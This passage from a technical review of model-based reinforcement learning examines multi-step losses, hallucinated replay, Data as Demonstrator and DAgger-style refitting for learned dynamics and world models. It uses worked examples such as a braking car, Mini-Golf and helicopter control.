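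With 1 percent noise, returns fell sharply for every model. The multi-step models chosen for their R² did no better than the baseline, even though the multi-step loss had raised R² from 0.54 to as much as 0.68 in this setting. Choosing β by the return itself produced a marginal gain at horizon 10, but this requires testing each policy on the real system, which learning from a fixed dataset is supposed to avoid.

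The 2023 experiments had been no more encouraging. Benechehab and colleagues trained policies on four Cartpole datasets with three random seeds each. On three of the datasets, the differences from the one-step model were within the margin of error. On the fourth, collected with random actions, the one-step model did better, scoring 309 against 179 to 215 for the multi-step models, and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

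Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024) call the weak returns surprising in the conference version, *A Study of the Weighted Multi-step Loss Impact on the Predictive Error*. They suggest three causes: the mismatch between predictive accuracy and return, the difficulty of training through repeated calls to the model, and the large number of possible weightings, of which they searched only the exponential family. They tested returns on only one system, so the result may not generalise.

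### Why longer loss horizons stop helping

Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) had already found that short loss horizons work best. In *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, they tried horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They chose 2 and used it for all their tasks. Horizons of 2 or 4 could improve the return, while 8 could reduce it.

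Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, found that 3 to 5 steps worked best, although their planner looked between 19 and 125 steps ahead. As they lengthened the loss horizon, the prediction error over half a second kept falling, but on two of their systems the reward eventually fell too. (For Cartpole, a separate search over settings picked 20 steps, but the multi-step loss made little difference there.)

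Benechehab and colleagues attribute these results to weighting every step equally. That explanation fits the results of Lutter and colleagues, who summed the squared errors of the predicted states, better than those of Xu and colleagues. The loss Xu and colleagues used compares the predicted *change* at each step with the recorded change, and it doesn't square the error. For the braking car, the predicted change in speed is wrong by 0.05 m/s at every step, so the later speed errors don't dominate this loss, though training over eight steps could still make the model worse.

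In one task that Lutter and colleagues studied, swinging a ball on a string into a cup, lower prediction error did not guarantee higher reward. The model correctly predicted collisions between ball and cup on recorded actions, but the planner searched until it found actions that, according to the model, would send the ball through the bottom of the cup. A longer loss horizon can improve the average prediction without correcting this kind of error, because the recorded actions never led to that situation. A model with coarser time steps earned a high reward on this task even though its prediction error was ten times as large.

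Long rollouts also make the loss harder to minimise. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) shows that, as the rollout grows without limit, many different models can reach the same minimum loss. For example, in the system s(t+1) = θ·s(t), the state decays to zero for any θ between −1 and 1, so all such models give the same prediction for the distant future. The paper also cites evidence that longer rollouts make gradients noisier.

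Lengthening the rollout gradually might help, as List and colleagues recommended for fluid flows, but the evidence is mixed. Lutter and colleagues got lower rewards with such a schedule. *Beyond the Next Step* (2026) found a gradual schedule essential for stable training, though its model takes in action sequences of varying length instead of repeating single steps. *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (2026) trains on each horizon in turn, starting both from scratch and from the previous solution, and keeps the better result. It also replaces one multi-step term in its loss with a one-step or teacher-forced term, because this made training faster and more stable.

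*Evaluating model-based planning and planner amortization for continuous control* (Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) is the main counterexample to short horizons. Byravan and colleagues trained models with a multi-step squared error and used them to control a simulated ant and a small humanoid. According to Benechehab and colleagues, the loss had ten equally weighted steps, which Byravan and colleagues treated as a fixed design choice. Their success therefore shows that a ten-step loss can work, but doesn't show that it works better than a one-step loss.

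Much of the planner's performance also came from a learned policy that suggested actions to it. Without this policy, the planner scored about 10 points on the humanoid's hardest task even with the exact simulator, compared with about 730 for near-optimal performance. Byravan et al. also kept retraining the model on data the agent collected as it improved, whereas Lutter et al. and Benechehab et al. used fixed datasets.

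Some papers use a multi-step loss for reasons other than the return. *Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2019) used one instead of averaging over several models, because averaging slows planning. *RTS Smoother-Guided Learning of Physics-Based Neural Differential Models* (2026) deals with systems where sensors measure only part of the state. An error in an unmeasured variable may barely show after one step but become visible several steps later, once it has spread to the measured variables.

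### Jiang's counterexample

Some multi-step losses compare rewards instead of states. The best known is MuZero's, used in DeepMind's program for board and video games. The model starts from a recorded state, follows the recorded actions and predicts the reward at each step. The loss is the squared error of those predictions. Jiang proves that when the system is random, a wrong model can have a lower loss than the true one, even with unlimited data.

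His example has two steps, which can be illustrated by a driver reaching a fork in the road. Only one lane is open, left or right with equal probability, and the driver sees which one on arrival. The driver earns 1 for taking the open lane and 0 for taking the blocked lane. In the recorded data, the driver picked lanes at random. The wrong model predicts a third situation that never occurs, in which either lane earns ½.

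The true model draws one of the two real situations at random, independently of what happened in the recording. Given the recorded choice of lane, it predicts the wrong reward half the time, with a squared error of 1, so its expected loss is ½. The wrong model always predicts ½, and the actual reward is either 0 or 1, so its loss is always ¼.

The wrong model then makes wrong predictions for any driver who looks at the road. A driver who always takes the open lane earns 1, and one who always takes the blocked lane earns 0, but the model predicts ½ for both. If taking the blocked lane causes a crash, the model predicts only half as many crashes as the second driver has.

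The cause is easiest to see by splitting up the expected squared error. For a real outcome y and an independent prediction ŷ,

E(y − ŷ)² = Var(y) + Var(ŷ) + (mean of y − mean of ŷ)².

The true model has the right mean, but the loss penalises the variance of its predictions. Here Var(y) is ¼, and Var(ŷ) is ¼ for the true model and 0 for the wrong one.

The same problem affects losses on states if the system is random and the loss compares one sampled rollout with one recorded trajectory. Making the model deterministic removes Var(ŷ), but the model can then predict only an average. For example, if real cars pass an obstacle on either side, the average trajectory heads straight for it. The one-step squared loss also has this weakness.

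The counterexample does not apply to the noisy system that Benechehab and colleagues analysed, because its dynamics are deterministic and only the sensor is random. Var(y) is the same for every model and Var(ŷ) is zero, so the true θ has the lowest expected loss. Jiang also notes that Tian and colleagues (2023) found that the reward loss may be justified for linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs.

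Even in deterministic systems, the reward loss can need a huge amount of data to rule out a wrong model. In Jiang's second example, a wrong model predicts different states from the true one, but the same final reward for every sequence of turns except turning right at every step, for which it predicts 100 instead of 0. Random driving produces that sequence with probability 1 in 2^H, which for H = 20 steps is about one in a million. A planner that maximizes predicted reward would choose it. Standard one-step maximum likelihood avoids this problem because it compares next states, and the two models predict different next states for every right turn in the recorded data.

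### Scoring distributions instead of single predictions

Maximum likelihood also avoids the first counterexample, because it scores the probability that the model gave to the real outcome. The wrong model at the fork gives the two real situations a probability of zero, which is the worst possible score. Maximum likelihood is difficult to extend to several steps because, as Lutter and colleagues point out, there is no exact formula for carrying a distribution through a nonlinear model. They therefore limited their multi-step loss to deterministic models. Trained with that loss, these models did as well as or better than probabilistic models trained on one-step likelihood.

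Benechehab and colleagues tried a multi-step likelihood in which the model also learned how uncertain each prediction was. This set the weights automatically, since the likelihood divides each squared error by the predicted variance. Without noise, the likelihood gave more weight to the first step, and with 1 percent noise it weighted the two steps about equally. But the model's predictions at longer horizons were poor. The researchers suspect that the model underestimated its uncertainty, because training followed a single random rollout and measuring the spread of predictions requires several.

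Another option is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a set of sampled predictions with the real outcome:

CRPS = E|ŷ − y| − ½·E|ŷ − ŷ′|,

where ŷ and ŷ′ are two independent samples from the model. The second term compensates for the spread that squared error penalises. At the fork, the true model scores ½ − ¼ = ¼ and the wrong model scores ½ − 0 = ½, so the true model now has the lower loss.

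*Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) tests multi-step likelihood and CRPS losses, with teacher forcing and with free running, on chaotic systems and an unstable robot. It uses the same model throughout and changes only the loss. One-step training gets larger batches so that every method trains on the same number of transitions per update. A controlled synthetic example shows a failure of one-step training that the multi-step losses can correct.

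## Hallucinated replay: teaching a model to correct its own mistakes

Unlike a multi-step loss, which changes the training objective, **hallucinated replay** keeps the one-step loss and changes the training data. It adds examples whose input is a state the model predicted and whose target is the state the real system reached next, so the model learns to return to the true trajectory after a mistake. *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* (Talvitie, 2014) introduced the method to cope with a **misspecified model class**, a set of models that doesn't include any capable of representing the true dynamics.

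### One training pair

The procedure has four steps:

1. Start the model and the real system, or a recording of it, from the same state.
2. Apply the same actions to both, feeding the model its own predictions.
3. At each step, store the model's state and the action as an input, and the real system's next state as the target.
4. Train on these pairs along with ordinary recorded transitions, then repeat with the updated model.

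Suppose a quantity shrinks by 10 percent per step, so the true states are 1.00, 0.90 and 0.81. A half-trained model predicts 0.95 for the second state. The recording contains the pairs 1.00 → 0.90 and 0.90 → 0.81, and hallucinated replay adds 0.95 → 0.81. A model that has learned the new pair can be off by 0.05 after one step and still predict the correct value, 0.81, after two. Without that pair, even a model that matched the true dynamics at 0.95 would predict 0.855, which is 0.045 too high.

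But the new pair misdescribes the system, which actually goes from 0.95 to 0.855. If the system starts from 0.95, the model will predict 0.81 and be wrong by 0.045. If the quantity is a car's speed, the model now overestimates how fast the car slows down, which is the dangerous kind of error.

The distortion can fade if the model class contains the true dynamics. Fitting a single shrinkage factor to the three pairs by least squares gives 0.884, below the correct 0.9. The new model then generates a better pair, 0.884 → 0.81, and fitting all four gives 0.891. Another round gives 0.895. If the class is misspecified, the model keeps making mistakes, so some distortion remains, and the method helps only if the benefit of recovering from mistakes outweighs the loss of accuracy.

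With squared error, training on one of these pairs gives the same update as free running with stopped gradients. Unlike free running, hallucinated replay can store the pairs and reuse them after the model has changed.

### Mini-Golf

Talvitie tested the method on Mini-Golf, a game on a grid of 20 by 3 black or white pixels. The player chooses when to hit a ball, which knocks down a wall, bounces back to the left edge and then rolls towards a pit on the right. A cover slides back and forth over the pit, and the player earns 1 point if the cover is in the right place when the ball arrives. The model predicts each pixel from a patch around it in the previous two images. A patch nine pixels wide contains enough information for perfect predictions, but Talvitie used patches seven pixels wide, so the patch around a pixel beside the ball did not show whether the ball was about to bounce off the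 wall.

This small gap ruined the rollouts. Sometimes a stray black pixel appeared beside the ball, which never happens in the game itself. The models for nearby pixels had not been trained on such images, so they made more errors, and soon the image was meaningless. The planner ran 50 random rollouts of up to 80 steps for each action and chose the action with the best average reward. With a model trained only on real images, the planner did no better than acting at random.

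Planning was nearly perfect with hallucinated replay, even though the model's one-step accuracy was no better, and in one variant much worse. The stray pixel still appeared, but the model had learned that lone black pixels turn white.

The variants differed in how much of the input they replaced with predictions. Replacing one of the last two images worked best. Replacing them with images from a longer rollout worked less well, perhaps because long rollouts are mostly noise early in training.

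When Talvitie widened the patch to nine pixels, so that a perfect model was available, hallucinated replay learned more slowly than repeated training on real images. Starting it after 50 episodes removed almost all of the difference. But a late start hurt neural networks, because the sudden change in inputs reduced their accuracy. Very small networks could not learn to correct errors and large ones did not need to, so medium-sized networks benefited most.

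### Data as Demonstrator

Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, developed a similar method for forecasting and proved a guarantee for it. They called it Data as Demonstrator, because the recorded trajectory demonstrates how to correct each mistake. Venkatraman (2017), in *Training Strategies for Time Series*, sets out the algorithm:

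1. Train a first model, f₀, on all recorded pairs (x(t), x(t+1)).
2. Start the latest model at the beginning of each recorded trajectory and run it forward for the trajectory's full length.
3. Pair each predicted state x̂(t) with the recorded next state x(t+1), and add the pairs to the dataset without removing any old ones.
4. Train a new model on the whole dataset, and return to step 2.
5. After N rounds, keep the model with the lowest error on separate validation trajectories.

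The algorithm doesn't need gradients through a rollout, so it works with models that have no gradients, such as decision trees. It also doesn't need new experiments that put the real system into each predicted state and record what happens. Such experiments could be dangerous, for example if they required flipping a helicopter upside down. Some predicted states are also physically impossible, such as a pendulum whose weight is off its circular path.

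The guarantee applies to **no-regret** learners, whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Let F be the model class and f₁ to f_N the models from each round. Define

ε_N = min over f in F of (1/N) · Σ_{i=1}^{N} (expected loss of f on the pairs generated by f_i).

At least one of the N models has a loss, on the pairs it generates itself, of at most ε_N plus a term that goes to zero as N grows. For linear or kernel models with a regularised squared loss, a number of rounds roughly proportional to the horizon T is enough to find a model whose total error over T steps is at most proportional to T·ε_N, whereas the bound from the error recursion grows exponentially when L is above 1.

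However, ε_N is unknown in advance. If rollouts stray far from the recordings, the new pairs may contradict each other or the original data, in which case no model in the class will fit them all. Even the true dynamics do not fit pairs like 0.95 → 0.81. The proof also assumes unlimited new trajectories in every round, whereas the experiments reused one batch. For long rollouts, Venkatraman suggests discarding pairs in which the prediction is too far from the recording.

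The experiments compared Data as Demonstrator with ordinary one-step training on held-out trajectories. It reduced multi-step error by these amounts:

| System | Kernel regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 45% | not reported |
| Cart-pole | 57% | 35% |
| Hovering helicopter (simulated) | 43% | 0.3% |
| Video of a flag | 17% | 66% |
| Video of a beach | 20% | 76% |
| Video of a fire | 12% | 6% |
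| Video of an oil pump | 17% | not reported |
| Video of a wind farm | 3% | not reported |

The trajectories were short, at 30 steps for the pendulum and cart-pole and 16 to 26 frames for the videos. The effect depended heavily on the type of model. On the helicopter, the random forest's error started at 34 percent of the size of the signal and barely fell, while kernel regression's fell from 44 percent to 25. Error did not always fall from one round to the next, so the last step of the algorithm chooses among all the models.

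### From prediction error to value error

None of these forecasting models took actions as inputs, so the guarantee says nothing about planning. Talvitie (2017), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, supplied the missing link with a chain of bounds on the value error, the average gap between a policy's real and predicted total reward over T steps:

value error
≤ M · Σ_{t=1}^{T} γ^(t−1) · E‖D_t − D̂_t‖₁  (multi-step error)
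≤ 2M · Σ_{t=1}^{T−1} γ^t · E[1 − P̂(s′ | z, a)]  (hallucinated error)
≤ 2M · Σ_{t=1}^{T−1} (γ^t + … + γ^(T−1)) · E[1 − P̂(s′ | s, a)]  (one-step error)

Rewards lie between 0 and M, and γ is the discount factor. D_t and D̂_t are the real and predicted distributions of states and actions at step t. After the same actions, the real system is in state s and the model is in state z. The real system then moves to s′, and P̂ is the probability that the model gives to s′.

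The hallucinated bound is tighter when a model recovers from its mistakes, while the one-step bound ignores recovery. With ten steps, undiscounted rewards between 0 and 1, and a model that is wrong 1 percent of the time when it starts from a true state, the one-step bound is 0.90. This bound assumes that each mistake makes all the remaining steps wrong. The hallucinated bound is 0.88 if the model never recovers, which is barely lower, but only 0.18 if it always recovers one step later. In Mini-Golf, too, one-step accuracy did not distinguish a useful model from a useless one.

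Multi-step error bounds value error in any system, but the rest of the chain requires two assumptions. The first is that the environment is deterministic, so there is only one correct next state. If the model and the real system start in the same state, are given the same actions and end up in different states, the model must have made a mistake.

The second is that the policy is **blind**, meaning that its actions may depend on its earlier actions but not on the state. The same sequence of actions can then be run in both the system and the model. A planner that compares fixed sequences of actions, as many forms of MPC do, meets this condition during its rollouts, but a driver who brakes on seeing an obstacle does not.

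In these bounds, a prediction also counts as correct only if it matches the true state exactly, so they are as uninformative for the braking car as the simulation lemma was. They are most informative for systems with distinct states, like the images in Mini-Golf.

### When the system or the policy is random

To show why determinism matters, Talvitie considers a system that flips a fair coin once and then leaves it where it lands. A perfect model simulates its own flip, which disagrees with the real one half the time. If the real coin lands heads and the model's lands tails, the model correctly predicts that tails will stay tails, but the hallucinated pair has heads as its target, so even a perfect model has a hallucinated error above zero.

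The best fit to these pairs is a coin that keeps flipping at random, which is the same problem that Huszár found in scheduled sampling. Talvitie's 2014 paper had already noted one exception, which is that measurement noise does no harm if it is independent from step to step and doesn't influence what happens next.

A random policy can cause the same trouble in a deterministic system. Suppose one action places the coin heads up and another places it tails up, and the policy picks one at random and then leaves the coin alone. If the policy runs separately in the system and in the model, it will pick different sides half the time. Using the same actions in both solves this, but it creates a gap in the training data if the policy reacts to the state. When the real car brakes near an obstacle, the predicted car has to brake too, even if it is still far away. The model is never trained on what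 happens if the predicted car keeps going, which is what the policy would do there.

Talvitie argues that determinism is less restrictive than it sounds, because much apparent randomness, such as a robot's wheels slipping on debris, comes from details too complex to model. But if the model cannot observe those details, the problem returns, as it does with scheduled sampling.

Experiments with robots fit this account. *Improved Learning of Dynamics for Control* (Venkatraman, Capobianco and colleagues, 2016) extended Data as Demonstrator to systems with actions by pairing each predicted state with the action recorded at that step. The paper combined this method with fresh data from the latest controller. For a simulated helicopter, it greatly reduced the control cost, a penalty for missing the target and for using too much effort. On the cart-pole, adding motor noise reduced the benefit. The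 benefit was also small on a real robot arm with noisy motors at every joint, though that task was fairly easy. Venkatraman explains that, with such noise, the same commands produce a different trajectory each time. The benefit was much larger for a small wheeled robot that followed a blind policy, a sequence of commands fixed in advance.

### Rewards and costs at predicted states

Planning also requires a reward or cost for each predicted state, including states that could never occur. In another version of Mini-Golf, Talvitie added a scoreboard that showed the reward at the end of each game. A reward predictor trained on real images learned to rely on the scoreboard, but the dynamics model could not predict it, which made planning much worse. With hallucinated replay, the reward predictor learned to ignore the scoreboard and use other information, such as the ball's position.

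Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, turned this into a theorem. Under the same two assumptions,

value error ≤ Σ_{t=1}^{T} γ^(t−1) · E|R(s, a) − R̂(z, a)|,

where R is the real reward at the real state and R̂ is the predicted reward at the model's state. This bound is never larger than the sum of the usual reward error at real states and the hallucinated error of the dynamics. It contains no separate term for the dynamics at all, so a rollout can pass through impossible states and still be useful for planning, as long as its rewards match the real ones. The reverse also holds: in a simple video game, Talvitie found that planning could fail with a reward function that was correct in every real state.

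The theorem applies equally to costs, and it shows a weakness in any cost function trained only on real states. In every recorded crash, the barrier stops the car at 26 m, so the data include no car at 26.2 m and don't determine what the cost there should be. A dynamics model that doesn't represent the barrier well may predict 25.9 m at one step and 26.2 m at the next. A cost function that assigns a cost of 1 to contact at exactly 26 m is correct for every real state but misses this predicted crash.

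Training the cost function on predicted states can compensate for errors in the dynamics model. Hallucinated training pairs the braking model's predicted stop, 1 m short of the barrier, with the real cost of 1. With enough such examples, the cost function would penalize any predicted stop within about 1.7 m of the barrier, and the planner would brake earlier even though the dynamics model was still wrong.

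One drawback is that the cost function would also penalize a car safely parked a metre from the barrier. The 1.7 m margin is also right only for cars that start braking at 20 m/s. At 10 m/s it should be 0.4 m, but the final state doesn't record the speed at which braking began. Above all, the method needs recorded crashes, because without them the function is never trained on a cost of 1. The bound also counts a missed crash and a false alarm as equally bad, which a safety engineer would not.

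Timor and colleagues also allow for errors in a learned reward model. Their bound adds 1/(1 − γ) times the largest reward error at any state, real or predicted. With γ = 0.99, a largest reward error of 0.01 can add as much as 1 to the error in the total discounted reward. Testing the reward model only on recorded states cannot establish that its largest error is this small.

### Robot and video models in 2026

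Many video-generation models now train on their own output. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), Matrix-Game 2.0 sometimes replaces a true earlier frame with one it generated. *Sword* (2026) gradually increases the share of predicted inputs, which should avoid the sudden drop in accuracy that Talvitie saw in neural networks. *AR Forcing* (2026), a model for robot navigation, changes only the inputs and keeps the standard training loss.

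The closest modern relative of hallucinated replay is the robot model in *iMaC* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which generates video in chunks. During training, the last frame of each generated chunk becomes the starting point for the next, with gradients stopped, and the target is still the recorded video. Wu and colleagues argue that a robot's recorded actions provide a matching target. They say the method would not suit video generated from a text prompt, because many videos could fit the prompt and a generated frame would have no single correct continuation.

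That is reasonable for the robot's own movements, but less so for the objects it touches. Suppose the generated gripper narrowly misses a cup that the real gripper picked up. The target still shows the cup rising with the gripper, which teaches the model that a cup can rise without being held. The pair 0.95 → 0.81 has the same problem. iMaC's estimates of how often different robot policies succeed correlated strongly with real results on eight tasks. However, that correlation reflects the whole system, which also gives the model detailed images of where the robot will move.

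Generating a rollout for every update is slow, so some developers reuse stored errors instead. *Vorch-Director* (2026) describes how Matrix-Game 3.0 saves the differences between its predictions and the true frames and later adds them to true frames to create inputs with realistic flaws. Vorch-Director also matches the size of each stored error to the amount of noise at the current stage of generation.

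*Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to reward rollouts for visual quality. In its robot tests, average task progress was 0.667, compared with 0.558 for an earlier model, Ctrl-World, and 0.350 for the base system. The rewards do not explicitly enforce physical or geometric constraints, so a rollout could score well while showing an impossible contact.

*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) presents a theorem that training on rollouts lowers rollout error but leaves control success unchanged. The proof assumes that the states where planning fails are missing from the training data with or without rollouts. That assumption does not hold in Mini-Golf. Images with stray pixels never occur in the game, but hallucinated replay added them to the training data, and planning went from useless to nearly perfect.

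The assumption is more plausible when a planner tries unrecorded actions. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) compared dynamics models for legged robots over 100 steps of their own predictions. Even the design with the lowest error could predict stable, high-reward movement in situations that the training data barely covered. Hallucinated replay cannot correct such a prediction from a fixed dataset, because there is no recorded next state to use as the target.

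## Collecting new data where the current policy goes

When a planner favours actions that are missing from the recorded data, the only way to find out what they do is to try them. Ross and colleagues devised **DAgger** (Dataset Aggregation) in 2011 for imitating an expert, and Ross and Bagnell adapted it to dynamics models in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012). The adapted method repeatedly plans with the current model, runs the plan in the real system, adds the results to the training data, and retrains the model.

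### The loop

Each round has four steps:

1. Plan a policy with the current model.
2. Collect new transitions. Half come from running this policy in the real system, and half from a fixed **exploration distribution**, such as an expert's demonstrations.
3. Add them to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. Refit the model to the whole dataset and return to step 1.

After the last round, the user keeps the policy with the lowest real cost.

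Suppose the braking car's first data come from a cautious driver who never presses the pedal more than halfway. Half pressure slows the car at 4 m/s². A model in which deceleration is proportional to pressure fits these data perfectly and predicts 8 m/s² at full pressure. But at full pressure the tyres slip, and the car slows at only 7.5 m/s². The first policy starts braking 26 m from the barrier and hits it, but the run provides the first data on full braking. Refitting the model by least squares to equal amounts of half and full braking gives 7.6 m/s² at full pressure. The predicted stopping distance is now 26.3 m, so the planner brakes one step earlier, at 28 m, and the car stops in time.

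The new model is slightly wrong at both pressures, because no proportional model fits both. It still leads to a better policy than the first model, which had no training error.

Control engineers already used a similar method, refitting a model whenever its controller performed poorly. Ross and Bagnell's main change was to keep collecting exploration data in every round. If those data become a small fraction of the total, the model can fit them poorly while fitting the current policy's states well, and the loop may settle on a mediocre policy.

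### What no-regret learning guarantees

The data in each round depend on the policy, which depends on the model fitted in the round before. Ross and Bagnell therefore treat the rounds as a series of prediction problems and require a no-regret learner. Data as Demonstrator does the same. For many types of model, refitting to all the data so far with some regularisation is a no-regret method. The average regret, which is the gap in average loss between the successive fitted models and the best single model, typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N over N rounds.

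Let J(π) be the expected total discounted cost of a policy π. Fitting a model once to exploration data and planning with it gives a policy π̂ with

J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + planner error + ½(c_π̂ + c_π′) · H · ε,

while for the best policy from the DAgger loop

J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + planner error + c_π′ · H · (ε_model + ε_regret).

π′ is any comparison policy. c_π is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often π visits a pair to how often the exploration data include it. H equals γ/(1 − γ)² times the range of the one-step cost, and ε is the model's average error on its training data, measured as the L1 distance between predicted and true next-state distributions. In the second bound, ε_model is the lowest average error that any single model in the class can achieve on all the data the loop collected, and ε_regret goes to zero.

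Unlike the first bound, the second does not contain c_π̂. Half of DAgger's data come from the learned policies themselves, so the average error where those policies go is at most twice the average training error. For example, take γ = 0.9 and one-step costs between 0 and 1, so that H = 90 and the total cost is at most 10. Suppose the average error is 0.01 and c_π′ = 2. If the learned policy spends a tenth of its time in a situation that makes up a thousandth of the exploration data, c_π̂ is at least 100. The error term in the first bound is then at least 45.9, which exceeds the maximum total cost, so the bound guarantees nothing. The error term in the second bound is 1.8.

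The loop does not require an exact model. Ross and Bagnell guarantee that either the loop finds good policies or no model in the class has low error on the combined data. In the second case, the engineer needs a richer class. Fitting a model only once does not reveal whether the class is too limited, since training error can be low even when the resulting policy fails. But the guarantee assumes a good planner and exploration data that cover the places a good policy would visit, and the combined data may be harder to fit than the exploration data alone.

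### Hovering and flying in circles

Ross and Bagnell tested the loop on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and 4 controls, using linear models that could not match its dynamics exactly. One task was to hover in strong random disturbances, with or without a one-step delay that the current state could not capture. The other was the "nose-in funnel", in which the helicopter circles a point four times with its nose towards the centre. For hovering, they collected 100 transitions per round for 50 rounds, or 100 rounds with the delay. For the funnel, they collected 500 transitions per round for 100 rounds. Each result was the average of 20 repetitions.

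The experiments used three sources of exploration data: noisy states along the desired path, an expert controller, and the same expert with noise added to its controls. DAgger did well with all three on both tasks. In each hovering experiment, fitting the model once did well with only one source, and a user could not know beforehand which one.

On the hovering task, DAgger eventually outperformed the expert, whose controller relied on a linear approximation around the hover position. The disturbances and the delay kept pushing the helicopter away from that position, and DAgger learned a linear model suited to the states it actually reached. An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng, which used the expert only in the first round, improved at first and then levelled off. Ross and Bagnell attribute the plateau to the lack of further exploration data.

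### Adding hallucinated pairs

DAgger's assumption of a good planner often fails in complex problems. Talvitie (2015), in *Agnostic System Identification for Monte Carlo Planning*, showed that DAgger can perform poorly with a planner that evaluates each action by simulating random actions after it. The model then has to predict the results of random behaviour, but DAgger's data come from purposeful behaviour. DAgger-MC, the paper's variant for such planners, records random rollouts in the real system, starting from states reached by the current policy or drawn from the exploration distribution.

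In 2017, Talvitie combined DAgger-MC with hallucinated replay to make **H-DAgger-MC**. It runs the same random actions in the environment and in the model to produce hallucinated pairs. It also trains a separate model for each step of the rollout. The first model predicts from a real state, the second from the first model's output, and so on.

The test was Shooter, a simple video game in which a spaceship moves left and right along the bottom of the screen and fires bullets up at three targets. Each bullet costs 1 point, a hit earns 10, and a hit in line with the target's bullseye earns another 10. The model predicts each pixel from a 7-by-7 pixel patch of the previous image. The bullseyes slide back and forth, and when one is in the middle of its target, a single image does not show which way it is moving.

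A misplaced bullseye on its own would matter little, because the player can score without hitting one. In the model with the lowest possible one-step error, however, it leads to further errors, as the stray pixel does in Mini-Golf, and whole targets vanish from the predictions within a few steps. A planner using that model therefore finds little predicted reward for shooting.

The planner ran 50 random rollouts of depth 15 at every decision. Each round of training added 500 rollouts, and Talvitie averaged the results over 50 trials. In a second version of the game, the bullseyes did not move, so that the model class contained a perfect model.

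| Method | Moving bullseyes | Fixed bullseyes |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Poor | Poor |
| DAgger-MC | Poor | Good, better than H-DAgger-MC |
| H-DAgger-MC | Good | Held back by noisy inputs |

When the bullseyes moved, DAgger-MC still performed poorly with a separate model for each step, so the improvement came from training on hallucinated pairs. When the bullseyes were fixed, hallucinated pairs hurt performance because the later models had to learn from the earlier models' errors. In theory those errors eventually disappear, but this may take a very long time. The exploration data came from the optimal policy, which gave the learner an advantage because it is meant to find that policy itself.

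Talvitie proved a performance bound for H-DAgger-MC in which the model's contribution is

8M/(1 − γ) · c_π · Σ_{t=1}^{T−1} (ε_model,t + ε_regret,t),

where M is the largest one-step reward, T is the rollout depth, and each error is the chance of missing the exact next state at depth t. With γ = 0.9 and T = 15, this is smaller than the largest possible total reward only if the 14 models are wrong less than 0.9 percent of the time on average, even with c_π = 1. A model that has to guess which way a bullseye will move easily exceeds that. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is. Nor does the theorem promise the best *set* of models in the class, since a slightly worse early model might give the later ones easier inputs.

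### Why one shared model collapses

Keeping a separate model for every step is clumsy, and most methods use one model throughout. Talvitie tested a shared model in Shooter with fixed bullseyes. It did well when the training rollouts were short, but its performance fell sharply once they could reach the full depth of 15, even though a perfect model was available.

If the model loses a target deep in a rollout while the target is still present in the game, the hallucinated pair has empty sky as its input and a target as its output. The model then learns that targets can appear from nowhere. The same model also makes the early predictions, so targets start appearing in those too. The next round's rollouts contain stranger images, the corrections become more extreme, and the errors grow from round to round.

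With separate models, the tenth model trains on inputs from the first nine, so changing it does not affect its own training inputs. Short rollouts help for a different reason. Errors have less time to build up, so the model rarely trains on inputs so far from the true state that the correction does harm. In this experiment, the shared model did better as the training rollouts got shorter. Talvitie had no rule for choosing the length and no guarantee for the shortened version. Even H-DAgger-MC with separate models needed short rollouts at first, with the limit rising by one step every ten rounds.

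### Reusing each flight

Real trials are expensive, so Venkatraman and colleagues used Data as Demonstrator to learn more from each one. DAgger's outer loop collects trajectories with the latest policy, and an inner loop refits the model on hallucinated pairs built from those trajectories before the next planning step.

They compared this with DAgger alone over five rounds on the cart-pole and six on the helicopter, which started up to 10 m from its hover position. They ran three trials on the small wheeled robot and five on each of the other systems. They plotted the helicopter results on a logarithmic scale covering eight powers of ten. With random exploration data, DAgger alone often failed to find a stable policy, while the combination found one with either random or expert data. When they left out the exploration data and flew the current policy more often instead, the combination had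 no significant advantage, so the hallucinated pairs could not replace the exploration half of Ross and Bagnell's data.

Venkatraman also kept the model's training rollouts shorter than the control task. Longer rollouts can improve distant predictions but make those for the next few steps less accurate, and a bad early action can be disastrous on a helicopter.

### Refitting world models in 2025 and 2026

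A direct test of DAgger on modern world models gave disappointing results. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, studied planners that improve a sequence of actions by following the model's gradient. They ran the planned actions in a simulator, recorded what really happened, and refitted the model. They also tried adversarial training, which adds small disturbances to the model's inputs, chosen to increase its error. The table gives success rates on a block-pushing task and two navigation tasks:

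| Training and planner | PushT | Wall | PointMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, gradient planner | 76% | 80% | 68% |
| Refitted on planner's trajectories, gradient planner | 76% | 80% | 88% |
| Adversarial training, gradient planner | 92% | 96% | 98% |
| Original model, planner that samples many action sequences | 92% | 82% | 92% |

Refitting helped only in PointMaze, and even there it did not shrink the gap between the plan's predicted and actual final distances from the goal. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data may not be the main problem. Adversarial training made the planner's search smoother, with fewer poor solutions to get stuck in.

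This partly agrees with Ross and Bagnell's theory, whose bound includes a planner error that more data cannot remove. But the gap is the model's error at the planned actions, which is what the loop is supposed to correct. Perhaps the planner found new errors as quickly as refitting removed old ones.

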